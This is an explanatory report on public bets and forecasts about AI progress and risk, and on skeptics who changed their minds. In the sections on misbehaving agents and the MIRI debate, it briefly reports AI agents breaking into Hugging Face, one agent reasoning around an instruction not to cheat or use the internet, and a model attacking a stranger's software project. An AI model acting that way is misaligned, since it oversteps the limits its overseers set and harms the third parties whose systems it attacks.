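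The two men describe the terms a little differently. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, specifies number theory, a deadline of March 2030, and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. His standard is the quality of papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, which may be easier to meet than "the best few" because the journal publishes a few dozen papers a year. Litt is both a bettor and the judge, which is unusual, but his statement suggests that he isn't looking for a reason to avoid conceding.

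None of the famous results of autumn 2026 clearly settles the bet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is not number theory, and the work used about 10,000 agents, so it probably cost more than $100,000. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is number theory, but a mathematician steered it. OpenAI's October results were cheap and mostly needed only one prompt, so they fit the terms best, if Litt judges any of them good enough.

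Litt now worries about more than losing his bet. In August, he told a reporter there was a chance that high-quality mathematics research would stop and human expertise in the subject would be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). He was worried about his profession rather than human survival, but Hanson and Caplan have drawn no comparable conclusion from the bets they lost or expect to lose.

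### Marcus's offers to Musk

Gary Marcus has proposed more wagers than any other prominent skeptic, and they are more precise than his 2022 article on deep learning. In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 and named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
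2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
5. Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do three of the tasks. Others added to the stake, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) repeated the offer in Fortune. Musk did not reply.

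In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three, and he marked this as a later clarification. It makes the bet harder for Musk to win, but it isn't a new criterion, because Marcus had written from the start that the test was about the "general" part of artificial general intelligence, and three specialized programs would not show generality.

By April 2024 Musk was predicting that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus also drew up lists of harder tasks, and admitted that AI might manage some, but not all, of them by the deadline. Musk didn't answer that offer either. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the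 end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million and again got no reply.

Musk's silence shows little about what he believes, since people decline bets for many reasons. But without his acceptance, Marcus's most generous terms never became a binding bet.

### The ten tasks

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. They published its ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had achieved generality.

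A panel that both men accept will judge whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. The rules allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

No judge has ruled on any task yet, so the last column of the table goes by published results.

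| Task | Human level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | Unsettled |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Perhaps met by the end of 2025 |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times quality, without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Unsettled |
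| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partly met, by GPT-6 Astra on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert | Unsettled, though software can check whether a cited case exists |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Not shown; bugs remain common even in changes that pass tests |
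| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no help | The best people | No known example |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no help | The best people | No known example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no help | The best people | Arguably met by the Navier–Stokes result, if mathematics counts as science |
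| Convert proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check | The best people | Probably feasible, but nobody is known to have run the agreed test |

The last task became easier after Litt raised concerns about its structure. The judges may now use 20 papers that rely only on results in or close to existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics, but the AI must get all 20 right.

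In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". An outsider who graded forecasts for *2025 in AI predictions* thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 came a day after Marcus's post and the Navier–Stokes announcement came six days after it, so the rows for video games and scientific discovery have since changed. Brundage does not appear to have published his own count in 2026.

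On a generous reading, AI has done four of the ten tasks: the novel, the games, the discovery and the proofs. The film, the obituaries and the legal briefs would bring the total to seven. If AI writes neither a prize-worthy book nor a prize-worthy screenplay, Brundage can win only if it does all the other tasks, including bug-free code, and the judges accept a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery.

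Brundage's odds were also poor. He risked $20,000 to win $2,000, which makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. However, each man also promised to donate his own stake to a charity of his choice if he wins. The loser therefore gives up only the choice of charity, so the odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem.

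Scott Alexander thought Brundage had accepted terms too favorable to Marcus. In a post reproduced on a wiki page called *Miles Brundage*, he argues that Marcus's public statements make modern AI sound like mostly hype, while the bet requires Nobel-quality discoveries and Pulitzer-quality books. He worries that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but fall just short of writing such a book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. The bet's wording gives some protection against this, because the two men agreed only on what eight successes would show, and not that fewer would show that AI lacked generality.

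A comparison with the 2022 offer supports Alexander. Four of the five tasks Marcus offered Musk are also among the ten in his 2024 bet with Brundage. The fifth, cooking, is missing because the two left out robotics. The six new tasks include the book, the screenplay and the discovery. Under the 2022 offer, Marcus would lose if AI succeeded at three tasks, and none of the five, except perhaps the proofs, required more than a skilled professional could do. In 2024 he could lose only if AI also matched the best people in at least two fields. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI will achieve at least three of the 2022 tasks by 2030 at 96%.

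Marcus did explain the new tasks. He took some of them from the list he drew up after Musk went from predicting AGI to predicting AI smarter than any human, and a stronger claim calls for a harder test. He has not withdrawn the easier test from 2022. If a single system can do three of its five tasks in 2029, he should accept that it is AGI by that standard, whatever the judges decide about his bet with Brundage.

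### Scorecards that skeptics keep themselves

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a set of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and has reviewed them every January since. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which is demanding because such a prediction can fail at any time before that year but can't succeed until the year arrives. Marcus also quotes him as saying in conversation that no humanoid robot in use is even close to 1% as productive as a person, which a factory could check.

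Marcus writes a new list of predictions each year. By his own count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. He wrote that AGI did not arrive that year, language models and agents remained unreliable, GPT-5 was underwhelming and the economics looked dubious. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside assessment, also grades one of the 17 as correct, the prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks that year.

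How impressive a score of 94% is depends on what the predictions were and who graded them. "Underwhelming" was a fair description of many users' reactions to GPT-5, yet the model was almost exactly on the trend line of Epoch AI's index. Predictions that something will not happen this year are also usually right. If a breakthrough arrives in the twentieth year, a skeptic who predicted every year that it would not arrive will have been right 19 times out of 20 but wrong in the year that mattered.

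Marcus's list for 2026 has similar problems. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. OpenAI's president publicly disagreed in September, and Marcus can grade himself correct only by defining AGI differently than the president does. Marcus also predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of a bubble, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so no rise in prices could prove him wrong. To his credit, he expected this list to be less accurate than the last, because he thought the field had become more open to new approaches.

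### Scorecards that outsiders keep

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is a failing business propped up by hype. Luu calls Zitron the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen. Luu discloses that he owns shares in AI companies through index funds and once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. In 2022 he had also reviewed the predictions of famous futurists and found most of them wrong.

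His main example is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Zitron also named Google and Microsoft. Luu compared this with their accounts:

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026, from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
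| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

All three companies grew in both periods, so Zitron's score on growth is zero out of three. But his grade for "dying" depends on how literally a reader takes the word. Luu points out that a defender could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Zitron set no date, so this defense will work as long as Meta exists. If he had predicted that Meta's revenue would fall by 2026, he would have been wrong.

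Luu rejects the defense because it ignores the reasons Zitron gave. For example, Zitron relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. A scorecard that checks the reasoning as well as the result is harder to evade with vague wording, but it takes more judgment, which a critic can dispute.

Optimists also do badly on scorecards kept by outsiders. By 15 August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 forecasts. Only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The four wrong forecasts included Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the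 least cautious, so the one-in-five rate does not describe optimists in general.

A simple grade of right or wrong can also hide how close a forecast was. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave a 60% chance that one of the company's models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false. OpenAI announced its solution a little over eight months after the deadline, but the same scorecard would have graded someone who expected AI to need another century as right.

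### What the bets leave out

Nearly all of these wagers are about what AI can do or how much it earns. The blogger Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander on broader effects, and Kling quotes the offer in *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer would win if the economy remains basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, output and wages. He chose these measures because terms like AGI have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly". They track economic change well but are poor measures of danger, since an incident like OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face doesn't affect the unemployment rate.

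The bettors are also an unusual group. Caplan, Marcus, Barnett and Besiroglu have each made or offered more than one of these bets, and people who enjoy betting are probably more confident than most, or more willing to be wrong in public. Their record is weak evidence about the many skeptics who have never offered or accepted a bet.

In 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether the world would end, with the optimist paying first because nobody could collect after a catastrophe. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that if the world ends, the pessimist has had extra money to spend, and if it doesn't, the optimist gets back more than he paid. He later made the same arrangement with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still people on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030.

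This solves the problem of payment, but accepting the bet still says little about a person's beliefs. Doubling the money between 2017 and 2030 amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with no fear of AI might accept that rate just to borrow the money, while a frightened person might not think it worth the trouble. The outcome will not be strong evidence either. Someone who gave catastrophe a 3% chance by 2030 and someone who gave it none would both expect Caplan to be repaid, and repayment would favor the second person's view by odds of only 100 to 97.

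## Skeptics who became worried

Hanson's and Caplan's bets don't seem to have made them more afraid of AI, but several other skeptics have become worried. These skeptics' stories can suggest what changed their minds, but they can't show how often the same cause worries other skeptics, because they leave out those who encountered it and stayed unworried.

### Surprise at what AI could do

Douglas Hofstadter had long believed that human-level AI was possible in principle but too far away to worry about. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that he had expected it to take hundreds of years, but now thought machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people. His guesses were five years and twenty years, though part of him had no idea. He found this "terrifying" and thought about it practically every day, according to the excerpts in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning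 and AI*.

He cited Deep Blue's win at chess, programs that beat the best Go players, better translation, and finally models that could answer difficult questions and write poetry. Language models also contradicted his theory of the mind, because he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals pass in only one direction. (Readers of the interview pointed out that these models do have a loop, since each word a model writes is fed back in before it chooses the next.) If thinking needs less machinery than he had supposed, he no longer had a reason to believe machine thinking was centuries away.

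Only a year earlier, Hofstadter had written that conscious machines were at least decades off. He made that estimate in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the essay with the trick questions, and asked readers not to hold him to it because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looks. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue refuted this, he publicly drew the usual lesson, that chess was "more mechanical than we had realized". But in May 2014 he told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified, according to a 2019 book by his former student Melanie Mitchell. So for at least nine years, people who knew him only from his skeptical articles would have thought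 him calmer than he was.

Hofstadter called it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he was at least as upset by the idea that people would become as insignificant compared with AI as cockroaches are compared with people. He still distrusted the models, warning in the same weeks that treating them as trustworthy authorities was "a deep mistake" (The Decoder, *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*, 2023).

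Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made language models possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. He told Wired that his "litmus test" was whether AI could explain why a joke is funny, which he had said for years would take a long time. Then Google's model PaLM explained a joke he had made up, so it could not have copied the explanation. His other reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can share whatever any one of them learns, which brains cannot do. This led him to suspect that digital intelligence might be the better kind.

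Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had led him and many others to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it might be only years or decades away. LeCun knew the technology as well as the other two and saw the same models but stayed calm, so the models' abilities can't have been enough on their own to cause the change.

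Scott Aaronson's change is harder to measure. In 2008 he published a blog post titled *The Singularity Is Far*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists him at 2%, the lowest of its eight estimates of AI risk. But in his own essay from the same month, 2% is the largest risk of catastrophe he might accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, not his estimate of the risk. He was already working on safety at OpenAI by then, so he had taken the subject seriously for years before he conceded in a 2026 essay that Yudkowsky had been right.

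Before they changed their minds, all four seem to have been calm because they thought powerful AI was far off, as Andrew Ng did in 2015. They had not argued that it would be safe, so once it seemed close, they had little reason left to be calm.

### Noah Smith and the models that only talk

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, had a more detailed argument. In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he listed six ways that humanity could die out quickly and asked how a language model might cause each of them:

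- *Nuclear war.* Nobody sensible would let a chatbot's text decide whether to launch missiles.
- *Robots.* A robot doesn't act by reading and interpreting text. (This went out of date within a few years, when companies such as Physical Intelligence began building robots on models that handle language.)
- *Bioweapons and other weapons of mass destruction.* A model could teach terrorists only what a determined search of the literature would also find.
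- *Mass suicide, war or environmental ruin.* A model might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already try. People would also notice its smaller outrages first and be on their guard.

Smith did not separately discuss the sixth item, a catastrophe such as an asteroid strike. He then conceded that AGI might kill everyone, and that "some sort of autonomous multi-functional AI" might do so without being AGI. He was calm because language models were neither, since they only produced text, and only when prompted.

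That concession contains a condition, although Smith didn't present it as one. If language models are harmless because they can only talk when prompted, that reason no longer applies once they can act for long periods without supervision. AI agents can write and run programs, use websites and work unsupervised for hours, so they meet the description of an autonomous AI with many functions.

Readers had warned Smith at the time that they were worried about where language models were heading, not about the models of early 2023. He apparently replied on Noahpinion that the models were not a step toward AGI at all. This was the weakest part of his case because it was a forecast for which he gave little evidence.

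In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in early 2026, Smith admits the mistake. He writes that he would still have been right if he had said "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". A chatbot is only one way of using a language model. He had missed that code is also a language, and an easier one to learn because a program can be tested by running it. Critics of the mathematical results used the same fact to argue that AI's success in mathematics might not spread to other fields. Smith saw it as a reason to worry, because so much of the world runs on software.

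He considered several dangers. AI might cause a famine if it wrote all the software in farm machinery and the software failed when few people still knew how to repair it. He thought this less likely because a rival company's AI could probably fix the problem. An army of robots seemed to him even more remote. Engineered viruses, which had also been on his 2023 list, worried him most. He had dismissed that danger because he thought a model was no better than a search engine, but he now cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a test of practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

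Smith's estimates changed quickly. In December 2025, he still said he was not very afraid of superintelligence, in *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025). Around then he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.1%, and he later said he would have given perhaps 1% for the collapse of civilization. A couple of months later he raised his estimate for extinction or collapse to about 10%, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* In August, he gave a 10% chance that terrorists using AI to make biological weapons would bring down civilization, and a 30% chance that they would cause "truly world-changing" destruction, in *Here's how we're all going to die* (Smith, 2026).

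Smith's 10% estimate deserves less weight than his reasons for it. He told Shapira that he had asked several AI models for an estimate, and that they began at about 1.5% and reached 10% after he had "badgered" them. Pressing a model until it gives a higher number is weak evidence about the risk. Smith also looked at a study of forecasters whose answers clustered around zero and 10%, and decided that it was safer to act as if the 10% group was right. When Shapira asked what he would have said a year earlier, Smith first answered that it would probably have been 10% then too, meaning that he would have said so if somebody had described today's agents to him. At the time, he had been thinking about a godlike machine with its own aims, because that was the case Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about. He still thinks such a machine would have little reason to kill anyone.

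Smith had expected that as AI became more powerful and independent, it would either drift away from its instructions or refuse them. He was surprised that agents instead kept doing what they were told, like genies. The economist Chad Jones also influenced him by telling him that the worst effects of AI might arrive before the best ones. In his main scenario, an angry teenager asks an AI without safeguards to make a lethal virus, and it does.

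Smith has said he would worry less if there were proof that such a virus will always be extremely hard to engineer, or that nobody can easily remove an agent's safeguards. The first is in dispute. In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) acknowledge that several biologists have objected to his account. They reply that experts keep underestimating AI, and cite a forecast about when it would match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2034, but AI had done it by April 2025. Those forecasts were badly wrong, but passing a written test of laboratory skill is much easier than making a working weapon. Somebody has to grow a virus and test it, which takes far longer than the seconds a programmer needs to find out whether code runs.

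### Agents that misbehaved

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also changed minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organization and had put the chance of doom at 5% to 15%, so was never a skeptic in the usual sense. But the writer recalls feeling "deep down" that extinction or a serious loss of control was not plausible within a few years, and scoffing at the idea that an AI would try to escape during a laboratory test. After the attack, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds.

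An agent had reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet, and this detail made a particular impression. It is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked.

The same essay acknowledges that much of the change was emotional. Its writer admits to judging AI mostly by "vibes" and to choosing a moderate position partly because it was bearable. Someone who already put the chance of doom at 5% to 15% had allowed for events like this one and, by Carlsmith's rule, should not have needed to see one to take the possibility seriously.

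Smith, by contrast, said in the interview with Shapira, months before the attack, that agents going off track lowered his estimate of the risk. He argued that an AI that doesn't do exactly what its user wants might not carry out a murderous user's orders, much as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American missile attack in 1983. He also argued that a small disaster would warn people before a large one, since governments rarely act on a danger they have never seen.

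His first reason holds only if the AI happens to disobey in helpful ways, and OpenAI's agents disobeyed in order to steal. His second reason is stronger, because the attack did alarm people with power. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack when he called for the industry to slow down. But OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving since May, and that smaller warning did not prevent the attack.

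### What respected colleagues believe

Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, changed her mind more about the AI industry than about AI. In April 2023 she published the essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. According to the summary *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, she thought AGI that could act as an agent was more than ten years away, and doubted that current methods would give AI a good model of the world, an understanding of cause and effect, or stable goals.

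About a year later, Sarah Constantin wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by the essay. She had assumed that nobody would pay for robots trained with AI, because they made little business sense. Then Figure AI raised $675 million to build them. She had also wrongly thought that serious engineers and people who dreamed of AGI were separate groups, and that anyone insightful enough to build a true mind would see that it was a terrible idea. She now reasoned that individuals may be lazy or conventional, but the effective ones win when there is "a giant pile of money" for whoever builds the most powerful technology. She concluded that the industry would eventually create minds as intelligent as people's.

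She kept two of her doubts. She still believed that nobody can master the physical world without experiments, which also counts against Smith's fear that AI could design a working virus at the first attempt. She also thought that an AI would need a special quality of "agency" to reliably protect itself and gather resources, and that no model at the time had it. She admitted that she didn't fully understand what agency was, so it is hard to say whether the agents of 2026 have it. She wrote that, emotionally, she was still not worried.

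In a footnote she mentions that Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell take the risk seriously, as a further reason to stop dismissing people who talk about AGI. Hofstadter also mentioned an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Neither says that a colleague's opinion was decisive, but such opinions can make a worry respectable, and then people admit to one they already had. *AI 185 preference cascade* describes this happening in September 2026, when people were "finally" saying aloud that AI might kill everyone, even before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted many more to do so. Some of them had presumably changed only what they were willing to say, as Hofstadter seems to have done in 2023.

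Peers can also lower the estimate a person gives. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate of the danger was above 50%, but he usually gave 10% to 20% to allow for the views of people he knew who were less worried.

### Comparison with the skeptics' conditions

The causes of these changes overlap only partly with the conditions that skeptics had published.

| Cause | Who named it | Closest stated condition |
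|---|---|---|
| Surprise at AI's abilities | Hofstadter, Hinton, Bengio, Aaronson | Etzioni's canary about conversation |
| A new or underrated route to harm | Smith | Ng's early warning about bioweapons |
| Observed behavior | The writer on the swarm; Aaronson in part | The forecasters' question about dangerous abilities |
| Respected colleagues | Sarah Constantin, in part | The forecasters' question about other superforecasters |

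Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all warned about AI risk within months of GPT-4's release. Etzioni's canary therefore worked as a warning for them, though Etzioni himself was apparently not alarmed.

Smith's case fits less well. Ng had suggested watching for when drug companies could produce many cures cheaply. Smith did not wait for that, because he expects a virus to spread faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine. He was also alarmed by the agents' persistence, which is close to Narayanan's condition about a reliable agent. But Narayanan would have treated it as evidence about the speed of progress, while Smith took it as evidence of danger.

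Most of the stated conditions for concern are single events, but most of the skeptics who became worried describe a series of developments. Hofstadter lists developments from 1997 to 2023. Hinton is the exception, because he had talked about a single test for years and then treated it as passed. But he had offered it as a test of understanding and had not said that passing it would frighten him.

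### People who stayed put, and people who became calmer

A change of mind is more newsworthy than a repeated opinion. Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at about 50%, invited Smith back onto his show because Smith had changed his estimate, and remarked that prominent thinkers rarely do. Someone who had looked at the same agents and remained unworried would have been less likely to be invited.

Some skeptics did say publicly in October 2026 that they were unmoved. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discussed what the incidents with rogue agents had and hadn't shown. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He had objected to the term "artificial intelligence" since at least 2019. He also said that many of the young people raising the alarm at AI companies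 were naive and not really engineers. This is a poor description of Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio at all.

Other people have become less worried. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he had grown much more optimistic, because he thought his research on AI systems without goals of their own might solve the main technical problem. He had not gone back to his earlier view that advanced AI was far away.

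Hinton is a doubtful case. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Alpañés (2026) quotes him as saying that he is not a doomer and that there is a 1% chance AI "will destroy us". His 2024 figures were far higher, but they varied several-fold depending on whether he allowed for other people's views. Without a reason for the difference, the new figure doesn't establish that he changed his mind.

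A member of an online forum lowered a rough estimate of the chance of doom from 5% to 1% for three reasons. Forecasts of AGI seemed to be moving later, which would leave more time for regulation. Revenue was spreading among many companies, so no single one looked likely to escape government control. The public was coming to dislike AI, which would make it easier to restrict. Another member asked why these points justified a fivefold reduction. The estimate was explicitly based on "vibes". The first reason has since weakened, because AI progress sped up in 2026 and some forecasters moved their dates earlier again.

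## Whether those who warn of AI risk moved their goalposts too

Critics say people who warn of AI risk move goalposts too, finding a new reason to worry whenever evidence removes an old one. The four questions used to test a skeptic's record can also be used to test theirs. For someone who warns of AI risk, the condition is an observation they said would reassure them.

### Did GPT-4 solve part of the problem?

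Matthew Barnett, who bet that AI would get A's on Caplan's exams, made one of the most detailed of these charges. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he wrote that GPT-4 should have made Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger less worried. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had argued for years that advanced AI would probably pursue the wrong goals.

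Barnett's argument separates three things that an AI might do with human values:

- *Understand them.* The AI knows what people want, but it might lie about this or stay silent.
- *Specify them.* The AI gives people usable judgments of how good or bad an outcome would be.
- *Care about them.* The AI acts on them.

Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected that specifying human values would be hard, and that GPT-4 had made it look easier. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, but he was not. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and anyone could ask it to. It also generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett accepted that none of this showed that GPT-4 cared about human values.

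By his account, the MIRI researchers answered that making an AI care about human values had always been the hard part. Soares wrote that the "lion's share" of the problem was getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all. As he remembered it, people had always assumed that an AI could work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some of them.

The older texts partly support both sides. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother, who is inside a burning building, to be farther from its center. A genie could grant this by throwing her out. The person also wants her alive, unburned and much else, and Yudkowsky's point was that the full list is very long, which is a problem of specification. Yudkowsky has since added a note saying that the essay is not a parable about AI, a claim that one reviewer of Barnett's post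 found implausible.

Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* is closer to Barnett's reading, although its title sounds like MIRI's reply. It describes a superintelligence that comes to understand human values fully but still pursues the flawed goal its programmers wrote before they understood those values themselves.

The best evidence for MIRI's side is in its 2017 research agenda. It warns that an AI able to work out what people intend must also be built to pursue it, and compares such an AI to people who know why evolution made sex pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. But the same passage calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. It recommends that AI learn them from data, much as programs learn to recognize cats. In a talk the same year, Soares discussed the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom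 to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for AI to learn values and making sure it then acted on them.

So MIRI had made the point about caring before GPT-4 arrived. But it had also treated specification as a serious difficulty in its own right, and Soares left that out of his later recollection.

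MIRI's researchers had also been wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a reader's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 do before it could match people at science, and that the surprise changed some of their views. Barnett suspects that this mistake explains the old pessimism about specification, because an AI that understood language only just before it became superintelligent would arrive too late to help.

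Barnett can be right that progress on specification should have made MIRI's researchers less worried, even if they are still very worried. Suppose someone in 2017 gave people a 50% chance of specifying human values well enough and a separate 10% chance of making an AI care about those values. If a good outcome requires both, its probability is 5%. Solving specification doubles that to 10%, but the chance of a bad outcome falls only from 95% to 90%.

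They could also argue that specification isn't solved, because a more powerful system will find and exploit smaller errors in its goal. Barnett considers this standard unreasonable. He points out that the 2007 essay required only the judgments that the person making the wish would make.

The incidents of 2026 support MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked a stranger's software project even though it often called such attacks harmful when asked separately. A year after his original post, Barnett restated his argument, saying that language models usually follow instructions as users intend. They still usually do, but that is less reassuring when the exceptions include models breaking into other companies.

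None of the MIRI texts in this dispute promised that its author would relax once AI could specify human values, so MIRI did not break a commitment. But its researchers later described an old argument without the part that had held up worst, which is closer to what Marcus did with his 2022 article on deep learning.

### Kokotajlo's changing dates

The charge against Daniel Kokotajlo is simpler, because he publishes dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In January 2026, newspapers reported that he now expected this to happen later, including the Irish Examiner in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called the change "backpedaling".

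The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that several newspapers had compared two different statistics. 2027 had been the forecasters' most likely year for AGI, while the new dates were medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years, has 2027 as the most likely year and the end of 2029 as the median. Some reports had also taken a date from the group's website that reflected the assumptions of one member, Eli Lifland.

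But Kokotajlo's forecast moved later. The table gives his median dates for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The first two are rough conversions from answers he gave on Metaculus, and the last comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When he made the forecast | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
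| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

In the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, he pushed his date later by about two and a half years. He announced the change publicly and explained that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

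An announced revision like this isn't moving the goalposts, because Kokotajlo changed his prediction to better fit events that had gone against it. He has also revised it in both directions, as one would expect from Carlsmith's rule, since a forecaster whose revisions always go the same way should have anticipated the next one.

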